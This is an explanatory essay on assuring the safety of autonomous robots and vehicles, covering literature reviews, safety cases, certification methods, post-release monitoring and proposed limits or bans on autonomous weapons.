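Sárosi's scoping review of humanoid robots covers 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. It maps what researchers have studied without combining their results into a single estimate. Sárosi sorted the studies into four areas: physical safety, cybersecurity and software, standards and regulation, and ethical and social questions. Most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, softening contact with people, and coping with broken parts and falls.

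*Safeguarding autonomous systems*, by Müller, Jung and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart, covers a wider range of machines, including cars, ships, drones, factory robots and medical robots. The researchers searched two databases for papers about autonomy and safety published between January 2016 and April 2020. They selected 204, then excluded those that focused on security, repeated an approach they had already covered or contributed too little to their questions, which left 40.

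Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues surveyed their use on robots in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), which covers papers published from 2007 to 2018. The examples in those papers range from a household assistant to surgical robots and robot football. The same researchers condensed the results in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019).

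The notes by Bloomfield and colleagues on road vehicles report a project's experience with the self-driving golf cart described earlier and with small radio-controlled cars, rather than reviewing the literature. They list gaps in methods and standards as of February 2020.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop in Manchester in September 2024. Six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplaces, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation, gave talks about autonomous inspection robots. Groups then discussed four examples: a robot looking for landslips beside a railway, a robot photographing a room containing radioactive material, a pair of robots checking the legs of a pier, and a drone that finds and puts out fires. The answers are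 anonymous, so readers cannot tell which regulator raised which concern.

### Models of a changing world

Müller and colleagues found that 23% of the approaches they examined assume the robot's surroundings do not change. Another 47% allow for movement but rely on a fixed model of it. The first figure surprised the researchers because coping with unpredictable surroundings distinguishes an autonomous machine from an automated one.

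Only nine approaches substantially update their models while the robot is working, and they update just the map. A delivery robot using one of them could add a road closure to its model, but not worn brakes or a change in how crowds behave after a football match.

Other methods also rely on convenient assumptions. One method for driving through roundabouts can prove that a car will avoid collisions, provided that the car has the exact position and speed of every other road user. A method for assessing driving decisions assumes that everyone obeys the traffic rules. Another team trained a robot with a simulator that they assumed never classifies unsafe behaviour as safe. As with the warehouse robot on the oily floor, the reasoning can be sound but not apply where the robot works.

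Luckcuck and colleagues also list modelling the environment as a major challenge. In Manchester, participants worried about whether developers can define a robot's operational design domain completely. The group discussing the railway robot gave the example of trespassers, whom people can often deal with better than a machine.

### From evidence to approval

Most of the work that Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed describes a robot as a set of states and the possible transitions between them. They counted 33 uses of such models, compared with six for the next most common kind. Researchers then usually write the requirement in a formal logic and use a model checker to test whether the model meets it.

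A proof about a model of a robot applies to the real robot only if the robot's program does what the model does. In their survey, Luckcuck and colleagues call this step from model to program the "last link" and found that researchers had rarely been clear about it. Two of the survey team later helped build Safe-ROS, where the link was still missing in 2025 because one of the proofs covered only a simplified model. The survey also found that developers see formal methods as a complicated extra step. Researchers seldom share their models, code or realistic case studies, it found, so an inspector who receives such a proof has few others to compare it with.

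Test results are also hard to compare. Of the 40 papers Müller and colleagues selected, 28 based their case for safety at least partly on tests and other collected evidence, while seven used mathematical proof. But the papers had no common measure of safety. Those on vehicles often used the distance to obstacles, and about half of all the papers derived a measure from their own risk analysis. If one company reports that its robot stays 30 centimetres from obstacles and another reports that its robot detects 98% of them, a regulator cannot tell which robot is safer.

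According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the railway group at the Manchester workshop also said that the lack of established standards or benchmarks complicates approval. Participants wanted makers to state their assumptions, cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, combine simulated with physical tests, and show that operators can intervene. They also wanted tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI. The Safe-ROS prototype would probably not have satisfied them, because its navigation and safety programs ran on the same computer and used the same scanner.

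The nuclear group raised a danger other than collisions. If a mapping error makes the robot skip part of the room, it may miss a defect that later hurts someone.

### Retraining, people and security

Retraining a neural network can introduce new errors even when it raises overall accuracy. In an experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, a network classified records of computer traffic as attacks or ordinary sessions. Retraining it on more data raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test records, the retrained network misclassified 784 that it had classified correctly before. At 99% accuracy, it made about 1,700 errors, so nearly half were new.

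A pedestrian detector could develop the same problem, although this network did not control a vehicle. Suppose a car's camera software happens to recognise the pedestrians its laser scanner misses. If retraining improves the software on average but makes it overlook those pedestrians, the car may become more dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues did not study whether this happens in vehicles, but say their results do not rule it out.

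The reviews differ more on the role of people. In 63% of the approaches that Müller and colleagues examined, humans had no role. In 30% a person remained involved, but only a quarter of those, or about three papers, explicitly assessed the risk of human error. The regulators in Manchester repeatedly raised supervision, training and operators who lose track of what the robot is doing. This is probably because researchers can leave the operator out of a problem to make it solvable, while regulators have to consider who will operate the robot.

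The reviews also differ in how they treat security. Müller and colleagues excluded papers about security because other surveys had covered them, and Sárosi found that it received less attention than physical safety. Bloomfield and colleagues treat security as part of safety from the start of development, and they include the origin of training data and open-source software. Testing a car's brakes, for example, will not reveal that someone has tampered with the images used to train it to recognise pedestrians.

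### Agreement and progress

| Gap | Humanoids (Sárosi) | Safeguarding methods (Müller) | Formal methods (Luckcuck) | Road vehicles (Bloomfield) | Inspection robots (Abeywickrama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software | A growing research topic | Only two papers make decisions easier to understand | Not a main challenge | Retraining can cause new errors | Usual validation methods often inadequate |
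| Changing environments | Not a separate area | Most models stay fixed | A main challenge | Test conditions differ from real roads | A concern in several sectors |
| Security | Less studied than physical safety | Excluded | Not a main challenge | Needed at every stage | Needed from the design stage |
| Human interaction | Physical safety well studied, social questions less so | Human error rarely assessed | Mainly a matter of public trust | Human factors need better standards | A concern in several sectors |
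| Benchmarks | Not a separate area | No common measure of safety | Few shared case studies | Simulators need checking | Few that regulators can use |
| Evidence and approval | Standards lag behind technology | Arguments rest on doubtful assumptions | Weak link from model to program | Unclear how to combine simulation with other evidence | Safety case should start early |

Safety standards have advanced most for road vehicles since these reviews. When Bloomfield and colleagues finished their notes, UL 4600, the standard that requires a safety case for driverless vehicles, was still a draft. They also asked for standards on testing learned software and handling its training data, and ISO/PAS 8800 has covered both for road vehicles since 2024. The 2025 edition of the main standard for factory robots added cybersecurity requirements. Standards for humanoids have advanced less, because the one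 for robots that must balance is not due until about 2028.

Researchers have also published benchmarks for robots run by learned models, including ASIMOV and SafeVLA-Bench. These help compare models on household tasks, but a railway regulator could not use them to judge how reliably a robot notices a trespasser. Methods for showing that a program matches its model have barely improved for neural networks, because the tools that check the program itself still work poorly on whole networks.

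Assuring safety when the environment changes remains the hardest gap to close. Newer statistical methods let assessors reuse some evidence after a robot moves to a new city, but they don't help the robot detect that its own model has become wrong.

### Attention and danger

Counting papers shows what researchers study, which may not be what hurts people. Most of the robot-related deaths that Layne found in American workplaces happened during maintenance. Only one of the 40 papers that Müller and colleagues discuss concentrates on maintenance errors, and it is about strainers on ships. Engineers may reasonably regard switching off the power before a repair as a solved problem, but the papers still give little indication of how most of those workers died.

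The way reviewers select papers also affects the count. Because Müller and colleagues dropped papers that repeated an approach, their percentages understate how common the popular approaches are. They searched titles and catalogue entries for "autonomy" and "safety", so they could easily have missed a paper on fault detection that used neither word. They were surprised to find so little on monitoring.

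Workshops have a different bias, since they include only people whom the hosts invited and who chose to come. A research centre run by the university and Amentum, an engineering company, hosted the Manchester workshop, and the centre wants developers to plan for assurance from the beginning. Abeywickrama and colleagues report strong support for this among the participants, but people who saw no value in it probably didn't attend.

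The reviews are also not fully independent of one another. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis helped write both the survey of formal methods and the workshop report, and Fisher attended the ICRC's round table. Agreement among these three sources therefore partly reflects the views of the same people.

Armed forces publish little of their work on safety, so a search of academic databases will miss most of it. Müller and colleagues could find a paper about an emergency parachute for drones, but not a classified test of a munition's target recogniser.

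### The ICRC's round table

The ICRC looked to civilian machines, rather than military papers, for lessons on controlling weapons. Of the 14 outside experts who met in Geneva in June 2018, ten were researchers, from India, France, Britain, Switzerland, Australia, Spain, Japan, Singapore and the United States. The others were Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind, the Indian disarmament diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, and Anja Kaspersen and Kerstin Vignard from United Nations disarmament bodies. The group included nobody from an armed force or an arms manufacturer, and such a member might have challenged the comparison between civilian machines and weapons.

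The ICRC's 2019 report compares the rules for three kinds of civilian machine. The last column below applies these rules to a loitering munition.

| Machine | What the rules require | The same idea in a loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | An emergency stop that overrides all other controls, cuts the power and lasts until someone resets it; barriers to keep people out | Without power the munition would fall, and nobody can fence off the area it searches |
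| Aircraft autopilot | Controls that let each pilot disengage it quickly; no single failure that causes a catastrophe | The operator needs a working radio link, and one recognition error may kill civilians |
| Automated car | A warning when it cannot cope; a fallback such as stopping outside the traffic lanes | It can break off and circle, but only until its fuel runs out |

The aviation rules are the strictest. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the combined working life of all aircraft of that type. The ICRC describes industrial robots as highly predictable in their repetitive tasks and says the uncertainty comes from the people around them, so the rules for these robots focus instead on keeping people away or slowing the robot down.

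The ICRC concluded that safety standards for human control of weapons should be "at least as stringent" as those for civilian uses. This conclusion concerns only people's ability to control a weapon and does not require an army to adopt every civilian rule.

In 2019, the ICRC cited Californian rules that required a test driver to be ready to take control immediately. Civilian rules have since changed, and Waymo's cars now drive on public roads without one. A government could therefore argue that a weapon with a good enough record needs no supervisor either, but it would have to offer evidence comparable to Waymo's published crash record.

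### Should weapons meet civilian standards?

Some civilian safety methods can also be applied to weapons, even though weapons are designed to cause harm. The ICRC says that civilian standards aim to avoid harm, while standards for weapons should minimise indiscriminate effects and other unintended consequences. For example, an army that wants to destroy a lorry has good reason to want a reliable way to call off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside it. Engineers can grade the electronics behind that command in much the same way as they grade a factory robot's emergency stop.

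The objection is stronger for target recognition, because the main civilian standards set no general limit on how often learned software may fail to recognise a person. An "at least as stringent" requirement therefore gives testers no figure for the part of an autonomous weapon most likely to choose the wrong target.

War also makes some civilian requirements impossible to meet, and commanders will understandably resist safety features that an enemy can trigger. If a munition must stay in contact with a supervisor, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If it breaks off its attack whenever it sees something unfamiliar, the enemy can protect lorries by covering them with unfamiliar patterns.

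But hostile conditions also make mistakes more likely. The ICRC cites an experiment in which image-recognition software classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Someone who can disguise a rifle as a harmless object might also make a harmless object look like a rifle, so that the weapon wastes its ammunition or kills civilians. The surveys of civilian robots offer little help with this problem, since Müller and colleagues left security out and Sárosi found less work on it. Hostile conditions can justify replacing a safeguard that will not work in war, but they are a poor reason to accept weaker evidence. An army that cannot keep a supervisor in contact with a munition could instead limit it to ten minutes in a small area far from any town.

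Governments can also reply that their own reviews are enough. This argument has some merit, because many civilian manufacturers also assess their own machines before applying the CE mark. The American military directive is stricter than the civilian standards in one respect, because it requires tests against an enemy who adapts.

The Tornado shootdown is evidence against relying on internal checks alone, because earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Civilian companies can fail in similar ways, as Cruise's incomplete first crash report showed. But Cruise answered to a regulator that had no stake in selling robotaxis, whereas the officials who review a weapon usually work for the government that wants it. Secrecy is not a sufficient reason to forgo an independent assessor, because one with a security clearance could examine the test results without publishing them.

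## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

An independent assessor can check a robot only if its developers have set out why they think it is safe, usually in a safety case. Other proposals are to certify robots in layers, keep checking them after release, restrict how armies use autonomous weapons, or ban some of them. Engineers have tried parts of these remedies on real systems, but there is little evidence yet of how much harm they prevent.

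### A safety case for a delivery robot

The reviews of civilian robots found that developers struggle to turn evidence into an argument that a regulator can assess. A safety case is meant to provide such an argument. A very short one for the delivery robot, with invented test results, might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will seriously injure a pedestrian less than once per million kilometres |
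| Context | Town-centre pavements in daylight, without snow or ice, at up to 1.5 metres per second, with one version of the software |
| Argument | The robot detects people at least 1 metre ahead and stops within 0.86 metres. If it misses someone, its bumper switch stops the wheels, and an impact at this speed rarely causes serious injury |
| Evidence | Braking tests, 3,000 detection trials without a miss, impact tests with a dummy, and 60,000 kilometres of driving without a serious injury |
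| Doubt | Braking is weaker on wet leaves, only 200 of the detection trials involved children, and the dummy cannot show what a fall would do to a frail person |

By the 3/n rule, 60,000 kilometres without a serious injury shows only that the injury rate is below one per 20,000 kilometres. The claimed limit is 50 times lower, so the safety case depends on the argument about detection, braking and impact. The 3,000 detection trials support a miss rate below 0.1% overall, but only below 1.5% for children.

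Writing down the doubts in the safety case shows engineers what to fix. The robot can stop within a metre on wet leaves only at speeds up to about 0.9 metres per second, so its makers could lower the speed limit in autumn. They could also run more trials with child-sized dummies. If the safety case had listed only successful tests, an assessor might have missed both problems.

### York's methods for learned software and whole robots

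The pedestrian detector is the hardest part of this case to justify, because nobody can read its rules. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for such components, with reusable patterns of argument and a process for producing the evidence they need.

AMLAS has six stages. For the delivery robot, engineers first define what the detector does and which hazards it affects. They then turn "do not hit pedestrians" into a measurable requirement, such as a maximum miss rate at one metre. They prepare the data in the third stage and train the detector in the fourth. In the fifth, they test it on images not used to develop it, including difficult ones. In the last stage, they check that it still works on the robot's own computer and plan how to monitor it.

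*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson et al., 2025) illustrates the method with a car's road-sign detector. Engineers add more and more artificial fog to test images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level with the fog they expect on the road. The car's computer may need a smaller version of the network with less precise weights, so they repeat the tests on that computer.

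Several teams have used AMLAS. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, and described a process that produces 34 items of safety evidence. Other teams have applied it to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends drug doses for sepsis. These projects show that engineers can follow the method, but not whether it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues still see open problems in defining precise safety metrics, justifying the choice of data and monitoring a system throughout its life. Their work focuses on conventional networks trained before release, so AMLAS is less developed for the language models that now control some household robots.

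A second York method covers the whole machine. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Decide how the machine should operate safely.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Check the design.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
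7. Prepare for operation outside the intended context.
8. Verify the result.

The seventh stage addresses the gap reviewers found in handling changing surroundings. If it starts to snow, the delivery robot must recognise that it is leaving its permitted conditions and do something safe, such as waiting beside a wall. The safety case therefore needs one argument for normal operation and another for snow.

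SACE relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", and it doesn't cover managing safety after release or the extra risks of several machines working together. Evidence of its use is limited. Mulvana, Hawkins and Osborne (2024) applied it to the initial design of a robotic glovebox for handling nuclear material. Engineers on a British defence project considered it for a very large underwater vehicle but struggled to find examples of SACE being used in real-world settings, according to *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*.

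### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

A detailed safety case can still be wrong about the main danger. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case, drawn up in 2004 and 2005, had missed this risk.

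Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case essentially a "paperwork" exercise in his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review* (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

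Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers wrote the Nimrod safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. The manufacturers left 40% of the risks open or inadequately controlled, including the one that caused the fire. Officials accepted the case during a PowerPoint session.

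Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the method encourages such mistakes, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid. The delivery robot's makers, for example, might count 60,000 uneventful kilometres as strong evidence of safety and never ask what happens when a toddler sits down in front of the robot.

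In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) claims that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who reviewed her paper, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence about safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules. A better test would compare similar installations with and without safety cases.

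Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped develop the York methods, defend safety cases. They reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also argue that nobody has established whether most safety activities work and are worth their cost. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers another untested method, but it is not evidence that safety cases work.

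Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and change how people write them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. A maker of delivery robots could also pay an engineer to look for ways the robot might hurt someone. This addresses confirmation bias, provided the engineer's pay does not depend on the robot being approved.

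Calculating a numerical level of confidence in a whole safety case is less promising. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that any proposed method of doing this would give trustworthy results in practice. An assessor should therefore be wary of a company that says it is 97% confident in its safety case, even if each test result is sound.

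### Certification in layers

Most standards cover a robot's physical behaviour better than its decisions. Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers so that regulators can check each with methods that suit it. In a drone, the reactions layer keeps the aircraft level, the rules layer follows the rules of the air, and the principles layer decides what to do when no rule fits or when following a rule would be dangerous. For example, a drone about to crash might enter a forbidden but empty area to avoid falling on a town.

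Regulators would have to state their requirements for autonomous systems more explicitly than they do for people. A program that directs air traffic could avoid every collision by grounding every aircraft, so the regulator must also state how much traffic the program should handle. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the tests people take for a licence and adding what examiners take for granted, such as a pilot's wish to stay alive. Some tests would need to change, because software could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them.

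The paper illustrates the framework with case studies in seven domains. These suggest that the framework can describe many kinds of machine, but they are not evidence that it would help regulators make better decisions. The principles layer is the hardest to certify, because someone must decide in advance which rules a machine may break.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper from the British nuclear robotics programme RAIN, gives more practical advice for hazardous sites. It makes seven recommendations:

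- Assess the hardware as well as the software, including whether the materials can withstand radiation.
- Include ethical risks in the hazard assessment.
- Combine proofs, simulations and physical tests, and use the strongest methods on the most critical parts.
- Make autonomous components as easy to understand and verify as possible.
- Define the robot's tasks clearly.
- Keep checking the robot while it runs.
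- Trace each requirement through to the finished machine.

The white paper also recommends placing a simpler "governor" between a learned component and the motors. Safe-ROS, the nuclear inspection robot described earlier, is a trial of much the same idea, though the paper's advice is much broader.

Eide and Holt's ARC proposal (2026) addresses a different gap, which is that a robot capable of a task may still be unsuitable for a particular place. The robot's AI model would be tested first, then an independent body would assess the whole robot, and finally the site's operator would authorise that one robot to do one type of task at one site. A robot with permission to deliver meals in a care home would need separate permission to work in a private house, and evidence from the care home would not count towards it.

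In one example, a meal robot begins under supervision. It gains more independence after at least 400 hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved injury or near miss, provided it has followed its fallback procedure 98% of the time. A minor injury or near miss would suspend its permission, and any harm to a vulnerable person would revoke it.

A robot that needed one intervention in 400 hours would just meet the second condition, but the 95% upper limit on its true rate would be about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the permitted rate. A robot that needed help once every 100 hours on average would still pass about 9% of the time. Automatic suspension also gives staff a reason not to report near misses, especially if they depend on the robot to serve lunch.

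Eide and Holt present ARC as a proposal for testing and acknowledge that nobody has validated its thresholds. They use the meal robot as an illustration rather than as evidence from a trial.

### Assurance after release

Even a good safety case becomes outdated when software or surroundings change. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not listed this hazard during design and had to revise their analysis when it emerged during deployment.

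Safety indicators are measurements that may reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots averages 10 emergency stops per 1,000 kilometres, but makes 20 in the first 1,000 kilometres after an update. If stops occur independently, chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one of every 300 stretches of that length. Engineers need to check the recordings, because the robots may be detecting people later or may have become more cautious. Someone also has to act on the warning. Nimrod aircraft leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave found that people came to treat the leaks as normal.

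Releasing an update to a few robots first, then gradually to more, limits the harm from faults that testing missed. If an update causes one serious injury every 10,000 kilometres, 1,000 robots driving 1,000 kilometres each would injure about 100 people, while ten robots would injure about one. There is a 37% chance that the ten would injure nobody, so a company should not go straight from ten robots to a thousand. A stage with 100 robots would almost certainly reveal the fault. Waymo also expanded gradually and has a good safety record, but it did many other things that could explain that record.

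Requiring approval for software updates could prevent some of this harm. An assessor could ask a company to repeat its earlier tests and examine every case that the old software handled correctly but the new software gets wrong. Regulators would also need a way to identify which updates affect safety.

Aviation has the most developed system for learning from accidents, and driverless cars have parts of it.

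| Arrangement | Commercial aviation | Driverless cars in the United States | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents | Companies must report many crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator | Armed forces report internally and publish little |
| Investigation | A body independent of the airline and manufacturer | NHTSA, and in some cases federal accident investigators | Usually the armed forces themselves |
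| Updates | The regulator approves significant design changes | Companies can usually release updates without federal approval | US rules require retesting, and a new senior review for some substantial changes |
| Use | Flight hours are widely available | Waymo publishes its mileage, but some companies do not | Figures are rarely public |

Under international aviation rules, accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. This encourages pilots and engineers to be candid. Compulsory reports are less useful when a company leaves out the most important fact, as Cruise did when it first reported a crash without disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Independent investigators can find such omissions if they have access to the recordings.

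Armed forces could give full reports of mistaken attacks to investigators with security clearances, and publish the number of such attacks later. The Nimrod inquiry is a precedent for letting an outsider examine a military failure. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it would have to transmit its data before impact, and jamming could prevent this. The US Senate's draft rule would require weapons to record how they select targets, but this would help only if the records survive.

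### Limits on use

Armies can also make a weapon easier to assure by using it in fewer situations. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, recommends combining three kinds of control. The first restricts the weapon, including its targets, search area and operating time. The second controls its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. The third lets people supervise the weapon and intervene.

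Suppose a munition searches 20 square kilometres for an hour and examines 500 civilian vehicles. Its users want no more than a 1% chance that it attacks any of them. If it examines $N$ civilian vehicles and wrongly attacks each with a small probability $p$, the chance of at least one mistake is about $Np$. They therefore need

$$p \leq \frac{0.01}{N}, \quad \text{which takes about} \quad \frac{3}{p} = 300N$$

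error-free trials to show. The table below adds one limit at a time and assumes that the number of vehicles falls in proportion to the area and time.

| Limits | Civilian vehicles examined | Highest acceptable error rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Area cut to 4 square kilometres | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Time also cut to 12 minutes | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
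| Targets also restricted to tanks | 2 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| Civilians also kept out | 0 | No longer the main question | Evidence that the area stays empty |

Restricting the targets to tanks helps because a simple check on size and shape could rule out most civilian vehicles. In this example, the check leaves two vehicles that resemble tanks, such as large excavators. The 600 trials must therefore use such vehicles, and engineers must separately show that the check works. Keeping civilians out of the area also changes what engineers must show. At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone and watch it on radar, but on land a family may cross a field to avoid a roadblock.

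Boulanin and colleagues warn that commanders still have a legal duty to judge each attack, even with these controls in place. They also found that no single combination of controls suits every situation. For instance, if an enemy can jam the radio link, the army must rely more on tight limits on targets, area and time. Their conclusions are expert judgements about which controls should help, based on research and a two-day workshop that used fictional scenarios. They did not measure how many lives the controls saved.

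The military objection is that limits make weapons less effective. The restricted munition searches a fifth of the area for a fifth of the time, so an army would need 25 of them to cover what one covered before. An enemy who learns the time limit can hide for 12 minutes. Supervision is expensive too. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula for the number of people needed to operate uncrewed vehicles safely:

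$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1,$$

where $N_v$ is the number of vehicles, $N_p$ is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. By this formula, one munition with one warhead needs three people and 25 munitions need 51, whereas many armies want one person to control several drones.

The objection also reveals a weakness in the safety argument. If the army launches 25 restricted munitions that together search the same area over the same hour as the original, they will examine about as many civilian vehicles. Limits on area and time reduce the total danger only if the army searches less, or chooses places and times with fewer civilians. Restricting the target type works better here because it lowers the risk per vehicle examined.

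A limit could increase civilian deaths if commanders replaced the munition with artillery that kills more bystanders. Judging that risk would require comparing the two weapons in the same conditions, which the public evidence does not allow. Tight limits may only slightly reduce the effectiveness of some defensive weapons. For example, a ship's missile defence can search a narrow part of the sky for fast objects and still do its job.

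### Prohibition

Some governments and campaigners want to ban certain autonomous weapons, but the November 2026 conference did not agree on binding rules. The ICRC wants bans on using autonomous weapons to target people and on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict.

The safety argument against unpredictable weapons is that commanders cannot justify an attack whose effects they cannot foresee. Landmines, which were reliable but harmed civilians indiscriminately, are the clearest evidence. A weapon that kept learning after launch might be worse, because even its response to a known target could change.

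Deciding what counts as unpredictable is difficult. Boulanin and colleagues say that a user must have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects where she uses it. A munition might meet that test over an empty desert but not over a town. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore be partly a limit on use, and states would still have to agree on how much certainty is reasonable.

The argument against targeting people is stronger, because a person's legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight may still have the same uniform and weapon. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that restrictions on the weapon and its surroundings are unlikely to be enough in such cases, and that a person may have to choose each target. The weapon would then be remotely controlled. A ban would remove the need to prove that software can reliably recognise surrender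 in combat, which no public test has shown.

Opponents such as Arkin reply that automation could reduce civilian harm because a robot need not shoot out of fear. Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is some evidence that machines can outperform people at a dangerous task. But unlike a driverless car, an autonomous weapon has to recognize whether people have surrendered, and enemy fighters may disguise themselves to deceive it.

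Autonomous weapons could have a lower error rate than soldiers and still make more mistakes. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 5% of attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in 3%. In 100 attacks, soldiers would make five such mistakes and the weapon would make three. But if the weapon is so cheap and safe for its own side that the army makes 200 attacks instead, it would make six. Alternatively, the army might win sooner and make fewer attacks overall. Nobody has published the failure rates or the evidence about commanders' behaviour needed to judge which is more likely.

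A ban would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell a drone that attacks only tanks from one that attacks people, and a software update could turn the first into the second. States could keep tamper-resistant records of each attack and let investigators examine them after a suspected violation. Few armies would welcome this during a war, although the records would also help them identify mistaken attacks by their own weapons.
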